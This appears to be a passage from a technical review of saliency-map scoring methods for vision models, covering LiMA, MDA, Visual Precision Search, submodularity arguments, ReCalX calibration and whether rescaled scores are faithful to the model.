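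On the five-region curve, equal gaps would score higher, with an Insertion Correlation of 0.75 against 0.57. The opposite result on real images probably means that LiMA's curves tend to have their large steps early, as expected from a greedy search. That result may not hold for the order given by an ordinary saliency map, where late jumps are likely to be more common. Neither paper reports applying the rule to such a map.

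The team reports no user study either. It argues that objective measures, not people, should judge explanations, because a person can't tell what a model relies on. In one example, LanguageBind responded to a clownfish only when the background around it was included. That is a good reason not to let people judge faithfulness. But the team also recommends the scoring rule because it makes maps easier to understand, and the evidence for this is one image shown twice, once with each kind of score.

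### Adapting the rule to object detection

An object detector outputs many candidate boxes, each with a confidence for every class, so there is no single class probability to follow. Chen and colleagues replace it with a "clue score". For each candidate box, they multiply its overlap with the target box by its confidence in the target class, and take the highest product:

$$G(S) = \max_{\text{boxes}} \;(\text{overlap with target}) \times (\text{class confidence})$$

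The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A region can therefore matter because it helps the model classify the object or locate it. The method keeps even low-confidence boxes because discarding them can leave the early search with nothing to guide it. Discarding boxes below a confidence of 0.35 lowered the insertion area from 0.546 to 0.486.

The rest of Visual Precision Search is simpler than LiMA. Its objective adds the clue score of the revealed regions to one minus the clue score of the remaining regions, and the step-down rule uses the same objective. An ordinary greedy search ranks 100 superpixels in 5,050 evaluations.

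Chen and colleagues tested the method on Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text descriptions of objects. They compared the method mainly with D-RISE, which adapts random masking to detectors.

| Dataset | Correctly handled objects | Insertion: new method | D-RISE | Deletion: new method | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 5 per class, 80 classes | 0.546 | 0.441 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| RefCOCO | 500 | 0.742 | 0.618 | 0.125 | 0.161 |
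| LVIS, rare classes | 165 | 0.370 | 0.281 | 0.028 | 0.029 |

The insertion and deletion curves in these tests plot the clue score, which the search also optimises, so a good result is even less surprising than for LiMA. The method also works without confidence scores. Florence-2, a detector based on a language model, doesn't provide any, so the search used box overlap alone. On MS COCO with Florence-2, the method scored 0.776 on insertion, against 0.748 for D-RISE, and 0.048 on deletion, against 0.097.

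The experiments test the two parts of the objective but not the scoring rule. The closest measure is the energy-based pointing game, which calculates how much of a map's total score falls inside the object's box and so depends on the sizes of the scores. On MS COCO the method got 0.205, barely above the 0.203 of ODAM, a gradient-based method with a far lower insertion area (0.310). On the rare LVIS classes ODAM scored higher, with 0.205 to the method's 0.179. Chen and colleagues suggest that the detector may rely on areas outside objects it was not fully trained to recognise, which would make the box a poor reference for the scores.

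## Whether later regions really contribute less

The scaling rule, MDA and LiMA's step-down rule all give lower scores to regions later in the order, whatever the model does. These scores are accurate only if those regions contribute less. The shape of the probability curve can't show whether they do, partly because the softmax flattens the curve near 1 even when every region supplies equal evidence. A better test is whether a region adds less when other regions are already visible.

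### Diminishing returns and rising curves

Write $G(X)$ for the model's response, such as the class probability, when only the regions in the set $X$ are visible. The gain from adding region $i$ is

$$\Delta_G(i \mid X) = G(X \cup \{i\}) - G(X)$$

The response is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns, if

$$\Delta_G(i \mid A) \ge \Delta_G(i \mid B) \quad\text{whenever } A \subseteq B \text{ and } i \notin B$$

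If the inequality is reversed, the response is supermodular. If both inequalities hold, it is modular, and each region adds a fixed amount regardless of what else is visible.

A rising probability curve is a much weaker condition than submodularity. It requires only that no region lowers the probability when the regions are revealed in one particular order. Even a curve whose steps shrink doesn't establish submodularity, because the steps come from different regions, while submodularity compares the same region in two contexts. Suppose region 1 alone gives a probability of 0.5, region 2 alone gives 0.1, and both give 0.9. If region 1 is revealed first, the steps shrink from 0.5 to 0.4. But region 2 adds 0.4 after region 1 and only 0.1 on its own, which violates submodularity.

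The opposite error is possible too. If one region always adds 0.1 to the class probability and another always adds 0.6, a saliency map that ranks them in that order produces growing steps, although neither region affects the other's contribution.

The curve is more informative when the order comes from a greedy search, because a step larger than the one before it then rules out submodularity. *PhaseWin*, which introduces a faster alternative to greedy search, gives a short proof. If the response is submodular, the region picked at step $j+1$ adds no more than it would have added at step $j$, when the search chose a region that added at least as much. So the steps can't grow.

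The paper plots such curves for two object detectors on the same image. Grounding DINO's steps mostly shrink, but Florence-2's curve bends strongly upwards. One image is little evidence of how common this is. The proof applies only if the search maximised the response that the curve plots, and these searches usually maximise a combined objective. An upward-bending curve is still a serious problem for rescaling, because MDA would flatten it to a straight line.

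### Two wheels and a hammer

Two invented cases show how regions can depend on each other. In a picture of a car, the classifier needs only one of the two wheels to reach a probability of 0.9. In a picture of a hammer, it needs both the head and the handle. The table adds a third case, in which the regions act independently.

| Case | Region 1 alone | Region 2 alone | Both | Steps, region 1 first | Average over both orders |
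|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wheels | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90, 0 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Head and handle | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0, 0.90 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Independent regions | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 |

The wheels are redundant, so whichever appears first gets all the credit, even though the later one is equally good evidence. The head and handle count as evidence only together, so whichever appears second gets all the credit.

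Averaging over both orders gives interchangeable regions an equal score of 0.45. But it also gives the same scores in all three cases, so the map no longer shows whether the model needs both regions or only one.

If both raw scores are 1, the scaling rule changes them to 1 and 0.1 for the wheels but leaves them at 1 for the head and handle. With two regions, MDA's average of the insertion and deletion curves covers both orders, so the fitted scores are always equal. Its tie-breaking factor then makes the first score 1.5 times the second. LiMA's rule always gives two regions normalised scores of 1 and 0.

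### Why the usual search objective isn't submodular

The original case for LiMA relied on a guarantee for greedy search. If an objective is submodular and never falls as regions are added, the search achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value for any given number of regions.

*PhaseWin* proves that the guarantee can't apply to the usual objective, except in a trivial case. With $U$ for the set of all regions, the objective is

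$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U \setminus X)$$

Apart from a constant, this is the keep-and-remove objective of Visual Precision Search. Adding the values for a set and its complement cancels everything except a constant:

$$F(X) + F(U \setminus X) = 2G(U)$$

Now suppose $F$ is submodular. An equivalent definition of submodularity is that, for any sets $A$ and $B$,

$$F(A) + F(B) \ge F(A \cup B) + F(A \cap B)$$

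Apply this to the complements of $A$ and $B$, then use the constant sum to replace each $F(U \setminus X)$ with $2G(U) - F(X)$. The minus signs reverse the inequality:

$$F(A) + F(B) \le F(A \cup B) + F(A \cap B)$$

So $F$ is also supermodular, and therefore modular. Each region then contributes a fixed amount, so sorting the regions once would give the best order without a search.

Because $F$ treats keeping and removing symmetrically, a region's gain is the same whether it is added first or last. Under diminishing returns, that gain can never grow as more regions appear, so it must also be the same at every point in between.

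If three parts produce a response of 0.9 only when all are present, their gains in $F$ are 0.9, 0 and 0.9, which fall and then rise. With only two regions, $F$ is always modular. It gives 0.9 to each wheel and also to the head and the handle, so it can't distinguish redundancy from synergy in these two cases.

The proof requires equal weights for keeping and removing. LiMA uses 20 and 5, so the proof doesn't strictly cover its objective. With those weights, the wheels would add 18 and then 4.5, so their returns diminish, but the head and handle would add 4.5 and then 18. The weighted objective is therefore also not submodular if the model needs some regions in combination. *PhaseWin* argues that vision models show both redundancy and synergy.

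Researchers who use these searches have mostly dropped the assumption that later regions contribute less. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses LiMA's search order as a training target, so that a classifier relies on the same parts of an image after a flip or rotation. The paper describes the search as inspired by submodular optimisation and doesn't rely on a formal guarantee.

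### Diminishing returns between groups of regions

*PhaseWin* replaces submodularity with weaker conditions. $F$ must never fall as regions are added, and three further assumptions must hold:

- **Groups.** The regions fall into groups, such as the parts of one object. Most of $F$ depends only on which groups have at least one visible region, and that part is submodular. Further regions from a visible group add only small amounts, always less than any new group would add.
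- **Availability.** The search doesn't discard every region of a group before it has picked one of them.
- **Alignment.** $F$ stays between two increasing linear functions of the response $G$, so a high value of one implies a reasonably high value of the other.

If the search nearly always picks a region almost as good as the best one and rarely discards a region, it again achieves about 63% of the best value of $F$, minus a small allowance for differences within groups. Under the alignment condition, this also gives a guarantee for $G$, but the guarantee is weak if the two linear functions are far apart.

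The paper shows with a counterexample why alignment is necessary. The regions form a chain, and $G$ counts the links between a visible region and a hidden one. This $G$ is submodular, but swapping visible and hidden regions leaves the count unchanged, so $F$ is zero for every set and the search has no basis for choosing one order over another.

The two wheels can meet these conditions, and so can the head and handle, because each region adds a fixed 0.9 to $F$ and can form its own group. Three parts that work only together violate the conditions, because the second adds nothing to $F$ and the third adds as much as the first. Three interchangeable parts, any one of which is enough, produce the same gains in $F$, so they also violate the conditions.

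It is less clear how often real images meet the conditions. The faster search uses early gains to decide which regions to re-examine, so how often it falls behind ordinary greedy search is indirect evidence. Its insertion area was lower by more than 0.10 in 13.1% of 27,000 comparisons on image classifiers, ranging from 7.7% on ResNet-101 to 20.1% on the ResNet version of CLIP. According to the paper, a region's early score was a poor guide to its later contribution in these cases.

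The paper attributes the gap to dividing the image too finely. In the three worst cases, using fewer, larger regions removed most of it. This makes sense for the hammer, since a single region that covers both the head and the handle leaves no interaction between them. Whether later regions contribute less therefore depends on the segmentation software as well as the classifier.

### Evidence from real images

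The best-known evidence that visual evidence accumulates steadily is from 2019. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* searched for the mask $m_a$ that gives the highest class score while revealing a fixed share $a$ of the image and blurring the rest. It then tested whether larger masks always did at least as well:

$$a_1 \le a_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi(m_{a_1} \otimes x) \le \Phi(m_{a_2} \otimes x) \qquad\text{for all } a_1, a_2 < a^*$$

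Here $\Phi$ is the class score, $m \otimes x$ is the masked image, and $a^*$ is the smallest area at which the score matches the full image's score. The condition held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. By default, the paper used the class score before the softmax from VGG16, an older network.

This is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. The method optimises each mask separately, so a larger mask need not contain the smaller one. The test therefore doesn't measure the effect of adding a region to those already visible. A larger mask can also do at least as well as a smaller one whenever there is harmless extra area to add.

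The cutoff at $a^*$ excludes the part of the curve where drops are most likely. In a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole, so the score must fall again as more of the image is added. The default masks cover 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image, so an image that reaches its full score at 10% passes automatically, because only one mask is below the cutoff.

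The condition also doesn't test for diminishing returns. The hammer's curve of 0, 0, 0.9 never falls, but its only rise comes at the end. At most, the 2019 result supports the assumption behind taking the running maximum of a curve, but it doesn't support making scores shrink.

More recently, *Less is More* counted the steps that changed the response by more than 0.5 as regions were revealed in LiMA's order. In three models tested with 1,000 correctly classified images, such steps were more common with more pre-training or greater capacity. A separate comparison on ImageBind counted only drops of more than 0.5 and found more of them in 1,000 misclassified images than in 1,000 correctly classified ones.

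The team cautions that these counts are not a formal test of synergy, since one region with a strong effect of its own can also cause a large jump. In the invented cases, the wheels and the hammer each produce one jump of 0.9, even though the wheels are redundant and the hammer's parts have synergy. To tell them apart, a researcher would at least need to know where in the order the jump occurred and what each region does alone.

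The drops in misclassified images are also partly expected. In the main tests on such images, LiMA found sets of regions that raised ImageBind's confidence in the true class to 0.756 on average. On the complete image, the true class must have a probability below 0.5, because another class scored higher. The curve therefore usually has to fall as the remaining regions are added, though not necessarily in one large step.

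Later regions matter a great deal in the examples that *Less is More* shows. A small set of regions is enough for the model to choose the correct class, but revealing the rest brings back the wrong answer. The paper treats this as evidence of how the model responds to the masked images and does not claim to have identified the cause of the error.

### What a falling list leaves out

When a map's scores must fall from one region to the next, a low score can mean that a region is redundant or that it is irrelevant. A car's second wheel and a patch of empty sky may both score close to zero, although the wheel alone would be enough to identify the car. The map also hides synergy between regions. If a hammer's head and handle are each useless without the other, the map doesn't show this, and the handle can't score higher than the head if it comes second.

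The scores are most misleading for regions that count against the class. These regions tend to come last in a good insertion order, so a decreasing list of scores ranks them lowest. In a misclassified image, they may have caused the error, yet someone trying to diagnose it would see them marked as unimportant.

The LiMA team defends its scoring rule partly on the grounds that a single list of decreasing scores is easier to read. A reader can start at the top and stop after any number of regions. A full account of the interactions would be too large to display, because 49 regions form 1,176 pairs, and the interaction within each pair can change depending on which other regions are visible.

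That is a good argument for publishing a ranked list, but not for treating the sizes of the scores as measurements. Some of the missing information is also easy to recover. Showing the probability curve next to the map would reveal late jumps and drops. Running the model on each region alone would take only 49 more runs and would distinguish the second wheel from the sky. Maps can easily show signs too, as *Less is More* does for misclassified images by colouring regions green if they support the true class and red if they support the wrong one.

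## Correcting the model's probabilities instead: ReCalX

The rescaling methods covered so far change the scores and take the probability curve as given. ReCalX instead corrects the probabilities before the scores are computed, because a classifier's probabilities become unreliable when part of the image is missing.

### Calibration and masked images

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration describes a group of predictions, so a single image can't show whether a classifier is calibrated. Gomez and colleagues instead call saliency scores calibrated if the scores are proportional to the regions' effects.

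Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, drew attention to the problem by showing that a 110-layer network was much more confident than accurate, while a small network of an older type was well calibrated. The fix they recommended, temperature scaling, divides every logit $z_k$ by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

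A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Researchers choose the temperature using labelled images kept out of training.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer networks such as ConvNeXt and EVA are underconfident rather than overconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On corrupted photographs, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy in both old and new networks. A temperature fitted on clean images could then make calibration worse. For EVA at the highest level of corruption, it raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.034 compared with no correction.

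Masking can also produce unfamiliar images. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example in which a vision transformer detected the tumour in a brain scan but classified the scan as healthy after irrelevant patches were blacked out, although the tumour was still visible.

Every point on a probability curve except the last is computed from a partly masked image. Suppose that when half the regions are masked, the model is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time. A curve that reaches 0.90 at that point gives the visible regions too much credit and leaves too little for the regions revealed later.

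### Fitting a temperature for each amount of masking

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, introduced ReCalX for methods that mask parts of the input and score them by the change in output. It uses a different temperature for each amount of masking:

1. Measure the perturbation level, which is the share of features masked. If $S$ is the set of visible features and $d$ the total number, the level is $\lambda(S) = (d-|S|)/d$.
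2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, typically ten.
3. For each bin, mask labelled validation images at random so that the level falls within the bin. The experiments used 200 images with 10 masks each, or 2,000 masked images per bin.
4. For each bin, find the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$ for the true class.
5. When explaining an image, look up the temperature for the current perturbation level and divide the logits by it.

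The predicted class stays the same because dividing all the logits by one positive number doesn't change which is largest.

Decker and colleagues also want the correction to preserve the information that the output carries about the true class. They prove that it does if each new probability is a strictly increasing function of the corresponding old one. Temperature scaling doesn't meet this condition with more than two classes, because each new probability depends on all the old ones. It still preserves the information, since anyone who knows the temperature can reverse the correction. But failing the condition does affect greedy searches, as discussed below.

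### The two theorems

The first theorem is about global explanations, which describe how much a set of features matters across the whole dataset. Write $f_S$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are visible, $f_\emptyset$ for its output when everything is masked, and $Y$ for the true class. The predictive power $v(S)$ is the reduction in average cross-entropy loss from revealing $S$. The theorem splits it into three parts:

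$$v(S) = D_{\text{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S, Y) - CE(f_S)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term compares the true class frequencies $P_Y$ with the prediction on a fully masked image. The second is the mutual information between the output and the true class, which measures how much knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the class. The third is the calibration error, the average divergence between an output and the true class frequencies given that output. If the model is calibrated for every set of visible features, only the mutual information remains.

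The first term is based on the assumption that a fully masked image carries no information about its class. This holds for a black canvas, but the insertion test often uses a blurred photograph as its baseline, and that still carries some class information. With a blurred baseline, a calibrated model's predictive power is the mutual information for $S$ minus the class information already in the blurred image.

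The second theorem is about local explanations, the scores for a single image. Let $\phi$ be the actual scores and $\phi^*$ the scores that the model would get if it were perfectly calibrated for every set of visible features. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{1}{d}\|\phi-\phi^*\|^2 \le 2\,CE^{\max} + \sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$$

where $CE^{\max}$ is the largest calibration error for any set. This version applies to methods that compute scores as a bounded linear combination of the model's outputs, including Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on masked inputs.

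Decker and colleagues conclude that calibrating the model on intact images isn't enough. That is reasonable, but their bound is too loose to give it much support. Shapley scores for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the left side can't exceed 4. At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the second term on the right is already 4.9, so the bound is uninformative even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

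When scores are taken from a probability curve and every $P_k$ is off by at most 0.05, a marginal contribution can be off by 0.10, because it is the difference between two probabilities. That error is larger than region 2's entire contribution of 0.08 in the five-region example. The scaling rule $r_i(1-P_{i-1})$ uses only one probability, so its error is at most 0.05 times the raw score.

### Calibration error before and after

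The image experiments used four ImageNet classifiers, including SigLIP, which matches images with text. The table shows the largest calibration error across all perturbation levels, with masked pixels set to zero or blurred. "One temperature" is ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on intact images.

| Model | Masking | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | zero | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
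| DenseNet121 | zero | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | zero | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | zero | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| ResNet50 | blur | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 | blur | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| ViT | blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP | blur | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

ReCalX reduced the largest error by 80% to 97%. Ordinary temperature scaling increased it for ViT with both kinds of masking. On tabular data, temperature scaling also increased this error in seven of eight tests, which covered two kinds of network and four datasets. ReCalX reduced it in all eight, though by only 7% in one.

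When pixels were zeroed, calibration error grew with masking in most of the image models, but ResNet50 was worst calibrated at low masking levels. A single correction for all masked images would therefore fit poorly. Using more bins usually helped, but going beyond ten added little.

The calibration results are convincing, because the improvements are large and were measured on at least 5,000 new samples per dataset. However, the method chooses its temperatures to minimise a loss that includes calibration error, so it matters more whether the explanations improve.

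### Changes in explanation quality

Decker and colleagues measured how much explanations change when the input changes slightly. They used LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation (which removes one feature at a time) on 200 ImageNet photographs. ReCalX lowered both average and maximum sensitivity for every model, method and kind of masking. For ViT with LIME and zeroed pixels, average sensitivity fell from 1.50 to 1.16. The smallest drop was from 0.777 to 0.776. Stability is useful, but a stable explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model, since a map that ignored the input entirely would also be stable.

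A more direct test was to remove the features that the explanations ranked highest, retrain the model and measure how much its loss grew. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original one. Wherever the two rankings differed on the four datasets plotted, the ReCalX ranking led to the larger loss. This is good evidence that ReCalX finds features that carry information about the true class. It is weaker evidence of which features the original model relied on, because retraining produces a new model. The test also covered only tabular data and importance averaged over 1,000 samples, not individual saliency maps.

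An earlier workshop paper, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, compared saliency maps with human judgements on 200 images. It reports two measures: the rank correlation with regions that people considered important, and the share of positive score inside the object's bounding box. These are the results for Shapley values:

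| Model | Human agreement: before | After | Share inside box: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.164 | 0.240 | 0.362 | 0.382 |
| ViT | 0.126 | 0.172 | 0.335 | 0.349 |
| SigLIP | 0.196 | 0.221 | 0.455 | 0.479 |

LIME also improved on both measures, but by less. Agreement with humans remains low after the correction. The object's location is also a weak reference, as it was in MDA's segmentation test.

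### What recalibration does to the curve

Each step of an insertion curve masks fewer regions than the last, so ReCalX may use a different temperature at each step. The table applies ReCalX to the invented five-region image, treated as a two-class problem. The temperatures are also invented and fall from 3 to 1 as more regions are revealed.

| Region | Share still masked | $T$ | $P_k$ before | $P_k$ after | Contribution before | After |
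|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 60% | 2.5 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 40% | 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Regions 2 and 4 used to contribute equally, but region 4 now contributes about six times as much. This changes the rescaled scores too. Under the scaling rule, region 4's score rises from 0.04 to 0.10, and LiMA's normalised score for region 3 rises from 0.20 to 0.50. MDA's fitted steps, before its correction for ties, change from 0.46, 0.20, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.02 to 0.45, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10. The corrected curve has more late rises, so MDA flattens more of it.

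A change of temperature can also give a region a contribution when it didn't change the log-odds. Suppose the log-odds are 2 and stay at 2 when a patch of sky is revealed. If revealing it moves the image into a bin where the temperature is 1.8 instead of 2, the probability rises from 0.73 to 0.75, and that increase is attributed to the sky. With 49 regions and ten bins, the image moves to a new bin about every fifth region. If the temperature rises from one bin to the next, the probability curve can dip even though no region lowered the log-odds.

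Switching to log-odds doesn't avoid the problem. In the earlier example, where every region adds 2, the log-odds run from −4 to 6. Dividing them by the temperatures from the table, and by 4 for the empty baseline, gives −1, −0.67, 0, 1, 2.67 and 6, so the last region now adds ten times as much as the first.

Whether that is an improvement depends on what the scores are for. If the model's outputs on heavily masked images exaggerate the evidence, the first region was weaker evidence for the true class than the logits suggested. But the model responded equally to all five regions, so a map meant to describe that response should give them equal scores.

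### A different choice of region

Recalibrating the curve doesn't change the order of regions if a saliency map has already fixed it. A greedy search instead chooses the order by comparing the class probability for several candidate regions at each step. These candidates all leave the same number of regions masked, so they share a temperature. A shared temperature can change which candidate has the highest probability, but only when there are three or more classes.

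Suppose a search for evidence of "dog" must choose between regions A and B:

| Region added | Dog | Cat | Fox | Dog at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Without the correction, the search picks A. At a temperature of 2, each new probability is proportional to the square root of the old one, and the search picks B. This softening raises the probabilities of unlikely classes by the largest factor. In region A, two other classes are moderately likely and both gain probability, while in B most of the probability outside "dog" belongs to "cat", which was already almost as likely as "dog". The predicted class is "dog" in every case, so a correction that preserves the prediction can still change the order of the regions.

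Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give a similar three-class example for a classifier that must rank two images by confidence. They expect such swaps to be rare because two images change places only at isolated temperatures. But the new order can persist. In the example above, B is ahead at every temperature beyond about 1.22. A search also makes many comparisons between nearly identical images, so near-ties should be common, and one early swap can change the rest of the order.

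The new order may be better. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) argues that calibration should make probabilities more comparable across inputs, and supports this by reporting smaller sets of candidate labels. That result is for ordinary inputs, and nobody appears to have tested whether ReCalX improves the order found by a method such as MDA.

### What ReCalX leaves unsolved

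ReCalX fits its temperatures on random masks, but an insertion curve reveals the most important regions first. An image showing its most important fifth is usually much easier to classify than one showing a random fifth, so a temperature fitted on random masks may make the model underconfident on the curve. A greedy search also has the opposite problem, because choosing the highest of many probabilities favours images on which the model happens to be overconfident. Fitting the temperatures on images revealed in the same kind of order would address both problems, but would require running the saliency method on the validation images first.

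Temperature scaling also can't correct a wrong prediction. If masking makes the model classify a scan with a visible tumour as healthy, then with two classes no temperature can raise the probability of "tumour" above 0.5. Sridhar and colleagues measure this skew by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and intact inputs, which temperature scaling doesn't change. Their method, MCal, replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz+b$ and fits the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ so that predictions on masked inputs match the model's predictions on the intact ones. Like ReCalX, it can use a separate correction for each masking level. MCal reduced the skew, often by more than retraining the model did. But it can change the predicted class on a masked image, so the resulting curve describes the corrected model more than the original.

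Even with perfect calibration, the curve would depend on the order. In the picture of a car where either wheel is enough for a probability of 0.9, suppose the temperature is 1.5 with one wheel hidden and 1 with both visible. Whichever wheel is revealed first then contributes 0.81, and the other contributes 0.09. The second wheel gets credit only because the temperature has fallen.

Saturation also remains after calibration. If a model is right 99% of the time after seeing ten regions, a calibrated curve should be near 0.99 by then, leaving at most 0.01 for all the other regions. For an underconfident network such as ConvNeXt, the correction may require temperatures below 1, which would make the curve level off sooner.

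## Whether rescaled scores are more faithful or only look cleaner

### How the rules compare on one curve

The table shows the result of applying each rule to the invented five-region image. The alignment penalty is averaged over the six points of the probability curve, and lower is better. The last column is the first region's score divided by the last region's, which is a rough guide to how steep the map looks.

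| Scores | Average alignment penalty | First score ÷ last score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores (flat map) | 0.060 | 4.5 |
| Scaling rule $r_i(1-P_{i-1})$ | 0.059 | 225 |
| MDA, after tie-breaking | 0.029 | 41 |
| LiMA's step-down rule, base 1 | 0.094 | 2 |
| LiMA's step-down rule, after min-max | 0.071 | last score is 0 |

The scaling rule makes the map 50 times steeper but improves its match with the curve by only 0.001. On a heatmap, most of the faint colour would disappear, and the result would look much more decisive.

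A steep map can match the curve well even if its scores aren't computed from the curve. If each region gets half the score of the one before (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on), the penalty is 0.038, which is better than every rule in the table except MDA. This works because the first region happens to supply half of the probability. The same scores would match poorly on a curve that rose late.

No map that keeps this order can get below 0.020, because region 3 adds more than region 2. MDA doesn't quite reach that limit because it minimises squared gaps and then breaks ties. These numbers only illustrate how the rules behave. A different curve could rank the rules differently, and we can't tell from one invented image how often a rule helps on real images.

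### The circularity objection

MDA's low penalty is also unsurprising, since MDA fits its scores to the curve. Scores taken from a curve will tend to match it, whether or not they describe the model more generally.

The order of the regions has the same problem. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Wang and Wang, who optimised directly for the outcome of removal tests. The resulting sequences changed the prediction as much as possible but did not reflect how the model behaves, as an explanation should.

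*Learn to Rank* explicitly trains a neural network, the explainer, to turn an image into a map that scores well on the insertion and deletion tests. During training, the method averages the map over a grid of between 7×7 and 28×28 regions, sorts the regions, and reveals or removes them in 16 steps. It then adjusts the explainer to increase the insertion area and reduce the deletion area. The team avoided training on individual pixels partly because the explainer could have exploited fine patterns that disrupt the classifier. They also varied the grid at random and penalised isolated peaks. These precautions make sense only if a map can score well for the wrong reasons.

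A reasonable reply to the objection is that the probabilities on the curve are real outputs of the model. A map whose scores are fitted to them is therefore still an accurate summary of what the model did as those regions appeared in that order.

But readers usually take a score to mean how much a region matters in general, including in combinations that the curve doesn't cover. With 49 regions, an insertion curve covers 50 of about 563 trillion possible sets. In the toy model of Edin and colleagues, inputs 1 and 2 together add 0.7, and inputs 3 and 4 together add 0.3. This model is small enough that we can check every possible set of its inputs. The table shows the average distance between the sum of the scores in a set and the model's output on that set.

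| Scores of inputs 1 to 4 | Error on the 5 sets along the curve | Error on the 11 other sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.7, 0, 0.3 (marginal contributions) | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 (average of insertion and deletion steps) | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 (all equal) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The marginal contributions fit the curve perfectly but do slightly worse on the other sets than four equal scores, which don't distinguish between the inputs. No list of scores does well here, because the inputs work in pairs. So the reply is correct for the curve's path, but scores that fit that path perfectly can still be useless for other sets.

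### Tests that the scores weren't fitted to

Other tests can check whether the fit carries over on real images. *Learn to Rank* ran one called ROAD, which fills removed regions with a noisy blend of their surroundings so that the shape of the gap reveals less information. MDA had led its rival TIS on insertion minus deletion, but on the same 5,000 images it scored 0.498 on ROAD, compared with 0.543 for TIS and 0.555 for the trained explainer. MDA's lead over TIS therefore disappeared when the method of filling the gaps changed, while the trained explainer kept its lead even though it was never trained on ROAD.

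ROAD uses only the order of the scores, so it can't show whether their sizes are right. The test that multiplied each pixel by its score does depend on the sizes, and MDA did much worse than TIS on it with all three baselines, though the gap varied a lot. With MDA's scores, the model lost an average of 59.8% of its confidence when black filled in the rest of the picture, 50.0% with grey and 36.2% with a blurred copy. With TIS, the losses were 14.2%, 11.5% and 8.0%.

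In another experiment in the paper, the team planted a known cause for the maps to find by adding a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses and fine-tuning a vision transformer on the altered data. The model correctly classified all sunglasses pictures with the circle. An explainer trained on the original model at first highlighted ordinary features of the objects. The team then updated it for up to five steps on each image, using the altered model and the same insertion and deletion objectives, and the maps shifted towards the circle.

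Optimising these tests can therefore identify a real cause, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the circularity objection. However, the paper shows this in only a few pictures, and finding the circle only tests location. The experiment would be more useful for evaluating rescaling if the circle accounted for a known share of the probability, because its score could then be checked too.

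### How the baseline changes the scores

The choice of baseline matters even in a linear model. Suppose the output is the brightness of pixel A plus three times the brightness of pixel B. In one image, A is bright (0.9) and B is dark (0.2). Replacing A with black lowers the output by 0.9 and replacing B with black lowers it by 0.6, so A has the larger effect. With mid-grey (0.5) as the baseline, replacing A lowers the output by 0.4, but replacing B raises it by 0.9. Pixel B now has the larger effect, and its sign has changed. Both results are correct because they measure differences from different baselines.

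*Back to the Baseline* derives the best deletion order for linear models in general. With a black baseline, the best order ranks pixels by value times weight, which favours methods such as integrated gradients and occlusion. With a noise baseline, the best order depends only on the weights, and the paper concludes that plain gradients are optimal. Its proof seems to have the direction reversed. Noise with a positive average raises the output most where the weight is largest, so deleting the pixels with the smallest weights first would give the lowest deletion area. Even with this correction, the best order still depends on the baseline.

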